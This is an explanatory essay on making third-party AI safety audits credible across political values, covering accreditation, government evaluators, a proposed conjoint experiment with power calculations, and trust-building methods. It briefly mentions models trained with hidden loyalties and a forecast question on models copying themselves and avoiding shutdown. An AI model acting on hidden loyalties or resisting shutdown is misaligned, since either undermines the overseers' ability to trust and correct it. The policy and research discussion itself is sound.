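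The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, is more concerned about what auditors look for. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed audit system could "neglect the AI harms that most impact people" or do more to protect companies than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. On this view, a team that excels at testing for cyberattacks may still be the wrong team if nobody on it would notice discrimination. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists a wider range of perspectives and expertise among the possible benefits of using outside auditors.

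Developers are more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum values the independence and expertise that outsiders can add, but describes their assessments as something to use "where appropriate". This wording would suit its members because it would let them decide when an outsider was needed.

Forum AI, a company that recruits experts to evaluate AI, is unusual in discussing political balance directly. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that having equal numbers from each side matters less than finding independent people who can "cross the aisle". The company also prefers well-known experts because they have reputations to lose. But someone who has been in public life for decades has usually expressed opinions, and a reader who dislikes those opinions may distrust the evaluation from the start.

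Most of these proposals would benefit the people making them. Accreditation would bring work to assurance firms. AVERI accepts free use of frontier AI companies' models but refuses cash from the companies and their executives. Several people who co-wrote its founding paper work for organisations that could do the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, though according to the paper, their names don't imply their employers' endorsement. Apollo has separately proposed that outsiders should examine how companies train their models, and it intends to do some of this work itself.

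These are commercial or institutional interests, which are different from cultural values. Schellman could presumably charge for an audit whether it covered biological weapons or workplace surveillance, so its support for accreditation reveals little about anyone's values. CDT is a campaigning group with no obvious fees to gain from wider audits, so its concern with harms to people more likely reflects its values. The business owner might therefore distrust Schellman's proposal as self-serving and CDT's as political.

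### Government as the judge

A government has advantages as a judge of AI models. It can legally require developers to give it access, it doesn't depend on developers' fees, and it can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, June 2026) provides for classified benchmarks. Governments can also agree on methods across borders. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has published best practice for third-party evaluators. China isn't a member, so the network is unlikely to settle the arguments over American tests of Chinese models.

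Classified tests may convince the officials who see them, but everyone else has to rely on what they already think of the government. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the framework that the government uses to review frontier models, saying the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Dillingham and colleagues make a stronger argument against relying on the American executive branch, which the president runs. They worry about models with hidden loyalties, which someone has trained to favour a particular person or group. The executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less to look for loyalty to itself.

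The executive branch also has a great deal of power over the companies. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they need, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases. Officials may not have to threaten anyone, because a company that wants quick approval or a contract can guess what they would like. The paper proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress instead.

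This argument is most convincing for audits of political bias. It is weaker for audits of dangerous capabilities, because a president of either party would presumably want to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But the same power could affect how officials describe a result, especially when the government is in a dispute with the developer or wants American companies to beat Chinese ones. An evaluator under Congress would avoid the conflict of interest within the executive branch, but it would still answer to politicians.

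Trust in government judgments may also depend on which party holds the White House, so the half of the country that accepts a certificate now could stop accepting it after the next election.

Several proposals therefore divide the work. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 draft federal bill from Rep. Obernolte's office, has provisions for both CAISI and independent verification. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have enough expertise or can move fast enough. They want private auditors to do the audits and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee them, like the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Politicians would have less influence over any one audit but would still have a say in the criteria.

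### What a credential can settle

The 2011 study gives a reason to doubt that credentials will end disputes about expertise, since participants disagreed about whether professors at leading universities were experts. But an auditor's accreditation could provide information that a professorship doesn't, because an accreditation body could remove an auditor for poor work, while professors seldom lose their posts for being wrong about the climate.

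Even so, a credential persuades people only as far as they trust those who award it. Suppose a register admits 90% of competent applicants and 30% of incompetent ones. Learning that an evaluator is on the register should then triple the odds that it is competent, by Bayes' rule. In the earlier worked example, after the evaluator reported "dangerous", the organiser was 78% confident that the evaluator was competent and the business owner was 46% confident. Learning that it was registered would raise these figures to 91% and 72%, narrowing the gap from 32 points to about 20.

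Now suppose the business owner believes that the officials who run the register admit anyone who shares their outlook, whether competent or not. She learns nothing from the evaluator's being on it, so she stays at 46% while the organiser still rises to 91%, and the gap between them grows to 45 points. A credential can therefore reduce disagreement if everyone trusts the people who grant it, but increase it if only some do.

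Financial auditing shows both the value and the limits of formal qualifications. Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after Enron's fraud was exposed, as evidence that auditors have a lot to lose. But Andersen was about as well credentialed as an auditor could be, and it still approved Enron's accounts. Investors at least found out that Andersen was wrong. If an AI auditor approves weak safeguards and nobody exploits them, its mistake may never be discovered.

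Formal rules can do more to secure acceptance from institutions than from the public. Under California's law, an unregistered firm can't sell an AI audit there, even if officials admire the firm. If a future rule required regulators to accept reports from registered auditors, they would have to accept reports even from auditors they disliked. They could do so without sharing an auditor's values or believing that the auditor is an expert. People who now object to METR's friends and funders could accept that it was legally qualified but start to question who had registered it.

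## An experiment that would test the claim

Researchers have to vary an evaluator's credentials, values and conclusions separately to learn which of them people respond to. The closest published experiment comes from Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*. They told 1,776 people about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and long experience of the subject, or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Some participants read that the researcher was pro-life, some read that the researcher was pro-choice, and the rest read nothing about the researcher's views.

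Sharing the participant's views raised trust in a researcher more than twice as much as being well qualified did. The less-qualified researcher averaged 5.05 on the trust measure among participants who shared the researcher's views, while the well-qualified one averaged 4.01 among participants who didn't. But good qualifications raised trust about as much among participants who disagreed with the researcher as among those who agreed, which counts against the claim that people accept experts *only* when the experts share their values.

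The researcher's views were about abortion itself, so the experiment can't separate a match in values from a match in position. Güngör and colleagues also averaged ratings of trustworthiness, expertise and credibility, which causes the same problem as the merged survey item in the 2011 study. Asking people what they care about wouldn't help. The 208 people in a separate survey didn't rate an expert's politics as highly relevant, but an expert's views clearly affected judgments in the abortion experiment.

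The design below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it.

### The evaluators

Participants read about fictional AI evaluators. As in other conjoint experiments, a computer chooses each feature at random and independently of the others:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| **Value cue** | Director's newspaper column favours tradition and free enterprise, or equality and community, or the profile mentions no column |
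| **Credentials** | Strong or weak |
| **Type of body** | Private company, nonprofit, university team or government institute |
| **Financial tie** | The developer paid for the assessment, or paid nothing |
| **Finding** | "Dangerous" or "not dangerous" |

This gives 96 possible combinations. One participant might see this profile:

> Northgate is a private company that tests AI models. Its lead tester has a doctorate in computer security and 12 years' experience. The model's developer paid for this assessment. Northgate's director recently wrote a newspaper column called "Less Red Tape, More Respect for Tradition". Northgate has assessed 20 models and found a dangerous capability in 10.
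>
> *On the next screen:* Northgate reports that the model is dangerous, because it can break into a company's computer network without human help.

The column has nothing to do with AI, because a column about AI would reveal the director's position as well as their values. Participants might still guess the position, so the researchers should first ask a separate group to read the columns and guess how each director would answer the worldview questions and how dangerous each thinks AI is. If this group guesses that one director is much more worried about AI than the other, the researchers should replace the columns. Alabrese and colleagues ran a similar check, asking 98 new participants to classify the political cues in the profiles from their study. Most classified them correctly, and the mistakes were mostly between neighbouring categories.

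Every profile includes the same record of 10 warnings in 20 assessments. Without this record, a participant could reasonably assume that an egalitarian director's team issues warnings more readily, and so give its warnings less weight.

Some combinations of features could seem absurd. In their study of election audits, Jaffe and colleagues required every combination to make sense. The financial tie here is therefore a fee for one assessment, which even a government institute could charge. They also kept the counting errors in their main experiments realistic to avoid misleading people about real elections. An AI experiment should likewise use a finding that real evaluators have already reported, and tell participants that the evaluators are fictional.

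The order of the features could also affect people's answers. Lundgren and Tallberg varied the order between participants but kept it the same for each person, and they described the options in neutral wording of similar length. Both precautions would work here.

### The questions

Participants complete the worldview scales about a week before they see a profile. They also estimate how likely it is that a leading AI model could break into a company's network, and how often a competent evaluator would get the answer right. The delay makes it less likely that the questions about government and equality will have people thinking about politics when they judge the evaluator.

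After reading the profile, but before learning the finding, participants say how far they agree with four statements:

- This evaluator has the knowledge and skill to test AI models.
- This evaluator is free of ties that could bias its judgment.
- This evaluator shares my values.
- I would rely on this evaluator's report when deciding whether a model is safe.

Participants respond to the same statements again after learning the finding. Each statement has six possible answers and no midpoint, so every answer counts as either agreement or disagreement. The main outcome is the share of participants who agree with the first statement, because the claim is about expertise.

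Asking participants separate questions doesn't guarantee that they will answer each one independently. Participants in the abortion experiment who shared the researcher's views also thought the researcher had spent more time studying the topic. In the shape-sorting experiment by Marks and colleagues, ratings of an adviser's competence and similarity correlated at 0.37, although the true correlation was zero. It would help to ask participants how many years' experience the lead tester has. If they remember a shorter career when the director's values differ from theirs, their dislike has affected even their memory of a plain fact.

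People who are asked the same questions twice may repeat their first answers to seem consistent. To test for this, a random quarter of participants could skip the first round. If their answers after the finding differ from everyone else's, the first round has influenced the second. The experiment would need a third more participants to keep the first round at full size.

### The regression

A regression estimates how much each feature affects acceptance while accounting for the others. The important terms are the interactions, which measure whether one variable's effect depends on another. For example, a director's column might raise acceptance among individualists and lower it among communitarians.

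In words, a participant's acceptance of an evaluator depends on the participant's worldview, the director's values and whether the two match. It also depends on the finding, whether the finding suits the participant's group, and whether it fits what the participant already believed. Payment, credentials and the type of body may matter as well. In symbols:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*G* + *b*₂*V* + *b*₃*GV* + *b*₄*F* + *b*₅*GF* + *b*₆*P* + *b*₇*PF* + *b*₈*T* + *b*₉*TF* + *b*₁₀*GT* + *b*₁₁*C* + type of body + error

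*Y* is 1 if the participant accepts the evaluator as competent and 0 otherwise. *G* is +½ for a hierarchical individualist and −½ for an egalitarian communitarian, and *V* codes the director's values the same way. *F* is +½ for a finding of "dangerous" and −½ for "not dangerous". *P* is the participant's earlier estimate of the probability of danger, minus one half. *T* is +½ if the developer paid and −½ if it didn't, and *C* is +½ for strong credentials and −½ for weak ones. The terms containing *F* drop out for answers given before the finding.

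*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) recommends coding variables as plus and minus one half to make the results easy to interpret. The coefficient *b*₃ is then a difference in differences. Suppose 60% of hierarchical individualists accept the evaluator whose director shares their values and 50% accept the other one, while for egalitarian communitarians the figures are 58% and 48%. The two groups favour opposite evaluators by 10 points each, so *b*₃ is 20 points.

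The main analysis leaves out the profiles without a column. Comparing them with the others would show whether shared values help an evaluator, opposing values hurt it, or both.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Before the finding | After the finding | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value match** | People rate evaluators with similar values as more competent | The gap remains, whatever the finding | *b*₃ |
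| **Position match** | No gap | People rate evaluators higher when the finding suits their group | *b*₅ |
| **Bayesian updating** | No gap, unless people think values are evidence of skill | Ratings depend on how likely each person thought danger was | *b*₇ |
| **Conflict of interest** | People rate paid evaluators lower, and any gap between groups depends on payment | The penalty is larger when the finding suits the developer | *b*₈, *b*₉, *b*₁₀ |

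More than one account could be right. An evaluator might lose some acceptance because of its director's politics and more when it reports something surprising.

People with the same worldview often disagree about AI, which helps to separate position match from Bayesian updating. If only prior beliefs matter, a business owner who is worried about AI should respond to a warning much as a worried union organiser does. The earlier formula implies that someone who thought danger exactly 50% likely should not change their rating of the evaluator after either finding. If such people still rate the evaluator higher when its finding suits their group, prior beliefs are a poor explanation for their ratings.

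However, *b*₅ could be close to zero because the two groups already agree about AI danger, so a low value wouldn't show that position match has no effect on other topics.

On the conflict-of-interest account, both groups should be warier of an evaluator the developer paid, especially if it reports that the model is safe. The groups might also differ in how much payment bothers them, and *b*₁₀ measures that difference. But if the director's column still matters when the developer paid nothing, worry about that payment can't be the whole explanation.

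### Why measuring prior beliefs is not enough

Including *P* in the regression doesn't fully separate biased reasoning from reasonable inference, because survey answers are noisy and *P* is only a rough measure of what people believe. Suppose one group thinks danger 70% likely on average, the other thinks it 30% likely, and half of the variation in answers within each group is noise. If one person from each group answers 50%, the best guess is that the first really believes about 60% and the second about 40%. They should react differently to a warning even if both follow Bayes' rule, and the regression would wrongly show the difference as an effect of worldview. Asking about danger in two different ways would help researchers estimate the noise.

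A more basic problem, as Little and Nunnari point out, is that researchers don't know the likelihood ratio, or weight, that each participant gives the report. Asking about a competent evaluator's accuracy only partly solves this, because participants might adjust their standards to suit their side.

Varying the order of the information would be a better test. A separate group of participants could read a short account of how the evaluator tested the model and what happened. Half would learn about the director's column before reading the account and half afterwards, and everyone would rate the evaluator at the end. Since both halves have the same information by then, Bayes' rule predicts the same ratings. If the director's values matter more when participants learn them first, those values have probably affected how people read the evidence. The column should always come first or last, because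 people remember information in the middle less well.

This test would miss bias from a motive that shaped only people's prior beliefs, because such a motive would produce no order effect. Little and Nunnari think this kind of motive is nearly impossible to detect with any design, but they consider it less harmful in the long run because enough evidence should lead people to agree. They found an order effect only when participants had to argue for a position, so some participants in the AI experiment could prepare an argument for or against releasing the model.

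### How many people it would take

Testing for an interaction takes many more participants than most researchers recruit. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reviewed 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power, or chance of detecting an interaction of typical size if it exists, was 18%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

The main test here has four cells, because two worldview groups each judge two kinds of director. With *N* people divided evenly among the cells, the standard error of the difference in differences is 4σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation within a cell. For a yes-or-no answer with acceptance near 50%, σ is about 0.5. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect *d* must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Therefore

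*N* = (2.8 × 4 × 0.5 / *d*)² = (5.6 / *d*)²

| Difference in differences | People per cell | People in four cells | Recruitment if only two worldview groups qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 points** | 196 | 784 | About 1,600 |
| **10 points** | 784 | 3,136 | About 6,300 |
| **5 points** | 3,136 | 12,544 | About 25,000 |

If the two opposed groups make up about half the population, as assumed in the last column, the study must recruit about twice as many people as it needs. The survey a week earlier could screen them cheaply. Including everyone and using their exact worldview scores would avoid excluding half the recruits, but people near the middle of the scales would provide little information about a clash of values.

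A 10-point difference in differences means that each group favours its own side by only 5 points. In the 2011 climate experiment, where the author's conclusion varied, the equivalent figure was 104 points. An effect that large seems unlikely for AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares Americans' views of different kinds of scientist from 2023 to 2025. Views of AI scientists were the most negative, but they were less politicised than views of climate scientists.

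A sample that is too small can exaggerate an effect as well as miss it. *You need 16 times the sample size* gives the example of a study with 80% power to detect a main effect, the average effect across everyone. If the interaction is half as large, the study has only about 10% power to detect it, and results that reach significance exaggerate the true interaction more than threefold on average.

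Schuessler and Freitag (2020), in *Power Analysis for Conjoint Experiments*, also warn against using small samples to study interactions and differences between groups. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) adds that researchers who don't formally test interactions can end up explaining differences between groups that aren't statistically meaningful. For example, finding a significant effect among individualists but not among communitarians doesn't by itself show that the effect differs between the two groups.

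The other randomized features don't increase the sample needed for the main test, because each cell contains a mixture of them. More complicated questions need larger samples. To test whether value match matters 10 points more after a "dangerous" finding than after a "not dangerous" one, researchers would have to compare eight cells, which doubles the standard error and raises the required sample to 12,544 people. Testing for a 10-point order effect would require the same number.

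The study would need fewer people if each person saw several profiles. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics, uses a common formula for the effective sample size, *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *N* is the total number of ratings, *m* is the number from each person, and ρ measures how similar one person's ratings tend to be. With four profiles each and a ρ of 0.05, about 900 people would provide as much information as 3,136 people who each saw one. With a ρ of 0.3, the study would need about 1,500.

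Schuessler and Freitag argue that this kind of adjustment is unnecessary when people choose between randomly generated profiles. It may also be too cautious for ratings, because researchers can compare how the same person judges different directors. But participants who see several directors may work out what the study is about, so the main test should use only each person's first profile, with later ones as extra evidence.

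### A neutral topic

Some participants should judge the same evaluators on a subject with no obvious political side, such as whether a model transcribes speech accurately. On that subject, a director's views on free enterprise give people little reason to expect a particular answer or to worry about the evaluator's priorities. If participants still rate evaluators who share their values as more competent, they are probably letting their liking for an ally affect how they judge an unrelated skill, as participants in the shape-sorting experiment seemed to do.

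If the gap appears only for dangerous capabilities, the explanation must involve the topic. People might be protecting their group's position, or they might reasonably think that values affect how an evaluator looks for danger. Detecting a 10-point gap on the neutral topic requires a separate 3,136 people, and detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps on the two topics would take 12,544 in total.

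### Officials, company staff and evaluators

The experiment should also include people who decide whether to act on evaluations, but they are few and hard to recruit. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 135 journalists. If each participant saw one profile, a sample of that size would have 80% power only to detect differences in differences of about 48 points or more. With eight profiles each and a ρ of 0.05, it could detect a difference of about 20 points.

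Their results also show the danger of a lopsided sample. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones, while the 5% penalty for Democrats was statistically indistinguishable from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal. Liberal and conservative journalists each favoured their own side. If only a fifth of the officials or evaluators in a sample belong to one worldview group, the study needs 56% more people than it would with an even split to have the same power.

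The profiles should suit each audience. Half of the officials could receive a written list of requirements for evaluators, which would show whether clear rules reduce the influence of values. Company staff could judge evaluators of both their employer's model and a rival's, which would help separate the influence of values from that of self-interest. Evaluators could read a longer account of the test, with a serious flaw in some versions. If they notice the flaw less often when the director shares their values, then shared values affect their judgment despite their training.

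### A choice with something at stake

Ratings have no consequences for participants, so the experiment should also measure what people do. Alabrese and colleagues measured newsletter sign-ups and found that people were more interested when the scientist's politics matched their own. In this experiment, participants could choose which of two evaluators' reports to read.

Reading a report isn't always a sign of trust, since people might read an opponent's report to look for mistakes. A better version would offer participants a small bonus for correctly guessing whether a model passed a particular test, and let them choose one evaluator whose answer they see before guessing. Someone who picks a poorly qualified ally over a well-qualified opponent would risk losing the bonus. It would also help to record whether participants follow the advice.

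### Results that would refute the claim

The word "only" is the easiest part of the claim to test. The most informative participants are those who see an evaluator who has strong credentials, opposes their values and is not paid by the developer. A study of 3,136 people would include about 392 such participants.

The researchers should decide in advance how many of these participants would have to accept the evaluator's competence to refute "only". The threshold can't be zero, because some people will click "agree" without reading. A reasonable rule would be to reject "only" if acceptance is clearly above 10% among people who pass an attention check. With 392 people, an estimate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Acceptance should also be above the threshold after the evaluator reports an unwelcome finding, since an evaluator is of little use if everyone loses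 confidence in it when that happens.

The analysis should use the values that the computer assigned to the director. People who accept an evaluator may decide afterwards that it must share their values. They would be left out if the analysis covered only people who said the evaluator didn't share their values, and the "only" in the claim would then look more accurate than it is.

It would take more evidence to refute the idea that values have any effect, and a result that isn't statistically significant would not be enough. With 3,136 people, the margin of error on the difference in differences is about 7 points, so there could still be a modest effect even if the estimate were zero. With 12,544 people, the margin is about 3.5 points, and an estimate near zero would rule out all but very small effects. The result should hold for both perceived competence and willingness to rely on the report,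 and for both the neutral topic and the dangerous capability.

Shared values might instead affect how independent people think an AI auditor is, but not how competent they think it is. This result would refute the claim about expertise, though many people might still not rely on the auditor.

An estimate of zero would also mean little if participants hadn't noticed the director's column. They should be able to say which director shares their values, and the experiment should detect an effect we would strongly expect, such as the benefit of strong credentials.

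## Ways to make an evaluation credible to people with different values

Nobody has run that experiment, so evaluators who want to convince people with different values have to borrow methods from research on vaccines, climate change and scientific disputes. A method raises deserved trust only if it helps sound evaluations more than unsound ones, and some of these methods would help both equally. For example, a likeable spokesperson can present a bad test as easily as a good one. Having a second team repeat the test is more useful because that team has a fair chance of exposing a bad test.

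### Experts with different values on one panel

In *Fixing the communications failure*, Kahan (2010) recommends having experts with diverse values vouch for scientific information. He argues that people will consider unwelcome evidence more openly if they can see that an informed person with their own outlook accepts it. This approach, known as pluralistic advocacy, shows the audience experts with diverse values on each side of a question.

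His main evidence is the HPV vaccine experiment. An early account, *Cultural Advocacy of HPV Vaccine* (2007), reports that participants were less divided when both advocates in a debate shared their worldview than when each argument came from the kind of advocate who usually makes it, or when they read the arguments without names. But in the estimates published later, the gap between the main worldview groups was only slightly smaller when the two advocates were equally close to the participant, or equally distant, than when the experts were unnamed. Each participant also saw only two advocates, so nobody saw a varied group on either side.

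An AI audit panel could use the idea differently, because its members wouldn't have to argue for a side. Suppose four people who have met the same standard of skill test whether a model can break into a company's network: a security engineer who writes against regulation, a technologist from a trade union, a retired military cyber officer and a university researcher. They follow one protocol and sign one count of the break-ins, then write separate opinions on whether the risk is acceptable. The business owner can see that someone with her outlook watched the test and accepts the count, even if she agrees with only one of the four opinions.

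A panel of four people from different organisations deserves more trust only if members can refuse to sign and can publish their reasons for refusing. Even then, the panel has run only one test, so a flaw in the protocol would affect all four members' conclusions. The developer would also have to give all four access to its model, which would take longer to negotiate and create more chances for a leak.

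Kahan also suggests presenting evidence in ways that don't threaten people's values, as in the geoengineering experiment. The panel could mention private security measures and insurance alongside regulation, as long as they would actually help.

### Findings that go against the source's side

People may also believe a source more readily when it says something they wouldn't expect from its side. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs tested this with 1,338 Americans in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018). All participants read an article in which a Republican senator called climate science unsettled. One group read only the article, while the others also read a correction from climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. The corrections were worded almost identically.

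The Republican politicians persuaded Republicans and independents most, raising these groups' belief that climate change was serious by as much as 15% more than scientists did. Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a correction from Republicans than after one from their own party, which shared party loyalty can't explain. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, the researchers think Republicans' statements in support of climate science may be persuasive because they can hurt the politicians who make them. The Republican congressman Bob Inglis, for example, lost a primary election in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

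The advantage over scientists is less certain. Only about a fifth of participants were Republicans, or roughly 65 in each group. In an earlier pilot with about 970 people, Republicans' belief that climate change was happening averaged 7.6 after a Republican correction and 7.2 after one from scientists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all participants in the pilot, scientists did slightly better.

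Later tests have had mixed results. Most used Donald Trump as an unexpected advocate of COVID-19 vaccines. Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump's comments about the vaccine. They estimated that the campaign led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total. That would be cheap, at about $1 per extra vaccination, but if the video had no effect, an increase that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

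*Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* surveyed unvaccinated Americans in April 2021 and found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. It suggests that opinions had hardened since earlier studies, which had more positive results. *Endorsements vs. information* reports that partisan endorsers often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and that Trump divided people. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often helped and rarely divided people.

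Messengers can come from outside politics. The Journalist's Resource describes a month-long experiment in two congressional districts that used climate videos featuring trusted messengers such as evangelicals and retired military personnel. Republicans' understanding of global warming improved considerably, though it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the messengers rather than the facts in the videos.

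The earlier AI example of the cautious evaluator and the one who dislikes regulation shows why an unexpected finding can deserve extra weight. If the organiser thinks a model is 80% likely to be dangerous, he should lower his estimate to 25% when the cautious evaluator gives no warning, because that evaluator rarely misses a danger. He should lower it only to 63% when the other evaluator gives no warning, because that one misses more dangers.

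But an honest evaluator can't choose to produce such findings, and people may disagree about which side it is on, as METR's critics do. Choosing a spokesperson with surprising politics is easier, but it doesn't show how good the test is.

### Opponents who agree on the test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and decide what would count as an answer before they see the results. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 of these projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most found the projects harder than ordinary research, partly because agreeing on methods took so long, but thought the results were better. Few gave up their original theory. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". But another team discovered that one of its own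 analytical choices was partly responsible for the conflicting results.

Everyone who responded had finished a project or nearly finished one. Researchers whose collaborations collapsed might have been less positive.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week discussion in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting events. They discussed how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments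 well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

The groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an evaluator then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median worried participant thought this 25% likely, and the median sceptic 1%. If an evaluator did reach this conclusion, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 1%, about ten times the original figure. But learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

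The expected change is small partly because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 0.1% likely can't expect more than a 10% chance of later thinking it at least 1% likely, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The sceptics' predictions of how they would respond to METR are encouraging for evaluators. But their actual responses could differ, partly because they made those predictions three years before METR became a political subject.

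Both groups expected to learn most from people like themselves. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their risk estimates. The median sceptic's view wouldn't change at all if those researchers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably trusted the reasoning of people like themselves, though participants might also have wanted to fit in.

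The choice of funder could have made the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk less convincing to outsiders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the project, and its staff helped find the worried participants. Critics of METR's donors would probably object to that. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also suggests that a smaller group who work well together, supported by research teams, might make more progress.

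A test of one model is a much narrower subject than the fate of humanity by 2100, so opponents may more easily agree on what would count as an answer. Before the AI Security Institute ran its Zero Energy test, a critic could have asked for a team to defend the network, and the two sides could have agreed that, for example, three break-ins in 12 runs would count as dangerous. The critic couldn't then have complained about the lack of defenders, and the institute couldn't have lowered the threshold after seeing the results.

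Eight weeks of discussion is a long time when developers release new models every few months, and a critic who wants to prevent the test could keep raising objections. A neutral arbiter and a deadline would help. One scholar in the survey by Isch and colleagues avoided conflict by leaving the analysis to a neutral co-author.

### Evidence that depends less on reputation

If a second evaluator replicates a result, readers have a reason to believe it even if they distrust the first evaluator. Suppose an organiser thinks a result is 80% likely to be sound and a business owner thinks it is 40% likely. Suppose also that a second team would confirm a sound result 90% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. If the team confirms the result, the organiser's confidence should rise to 95% and the business owner's to 75%, which halves the gap between them. If it doesn't, their confidence should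 fall to 33% and 8% respectively.

The benefit depends on who repeats the test. If the business owner thinks the second team belongs to the first team's social circle and would confirm an unsound result 80% of the time, its confirmation should raise her confidence only to 43%. The first team should therefore let its critics nominate the second team from among those with the necessary skills.

Repeating a test can be much cheaper than creating one, as it would be with Zero Energy, but a second team would still need the developer's permission to test the model without its safeguards.

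Published methods let critics look for mistakes without repeating the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audit procedures transparent and reproducible where feasible, but they also want to prevent developers from gaming the criteria. These aims can conflict, because a developer that knows the exact tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them. An evaluator could publish its scoring rules and the number of runs but share the tasks only with a second team.

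An evaluator that preregisters its threshold, recording it before testing, can't decide afterwards that two break-ins are alarming or that nine are acceptable. The wording has to be precise. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a worried person might imagine an AI that "resisted" being shut down as defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might expect something that met the definition only technically. Even a precisely worded threshold isn't necessarily right. The choice depends partly on values, so people with different values should have a say in it.

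Disclosing conflicts of interest is easy, but it can lower trust without helping people judge the work better. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. The physicians were less willing to believe and act on a trial when they read that industry had funded it, whether or not the trial was rigorous. Some suspicion of industry funding is reasonable, but a careful evaluator who discloses it could lose as much credibility as a careless one.

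Disclosure can also leave people too trusting. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough, so their estimates were less accurate.

METR's critics found much of their evidence of its conflicts of interest in METR's own disclosures, so a more secretive evaluator might have attracted less criticism. Disclosure earns more trust when the evaluator acts on it, such as by removing someone with a close tie to the developer from the assessment.

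### Objections to choosing auditors by outlook

Choosing auditors partly for their values could make auditing more political. In the research on scientists' political posts, people found neutral academics the most credible, so a panel that advertises its members' politics might lose more trust than it gains. Political groups might also fight over the seats and accuse their own members of betrayal for agreeing with the others. One compromise is to recruit people with different outlooks but describe only their qualifications in the report. Readers could still look up the members' politics, but most wouldn't, so the panel's range of outlooks would do less to reassure them.

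Another danger is false balance. If nine out of ten qualified evaluators think a model is dangerous, a debate between one from each side could make experts look evenly split. In the HPV vaccine experiment, reading one argument on each side from unnamed experts raised average perceived risk from 2.31 to 2.81 on a four-point scale, although the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had recommended the vaccine. A panel can reduce this danger by including members with different values but not reserving seats for particular conclusions. It should also report how many other evaluators have tested the model and what they found.

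Selecting for outlook can also admit weaker experts. Suppose 40 people are qualified to test a model, only four of them are hierarchical individualists, and skill is unrelated to outlook. If a panel reserves two of its four places for that group, the group's best two will rank, on average, about 8th and 16th in skill. Without the reservation, those places could go to the people ranked 3rd and 4th. The difference may not matter much if all 40 are very good, but it could if only a handful can find the hardest flaws. The panel could let its most skilled members run the test while the others help set the threshold, watch the runs and check the count.
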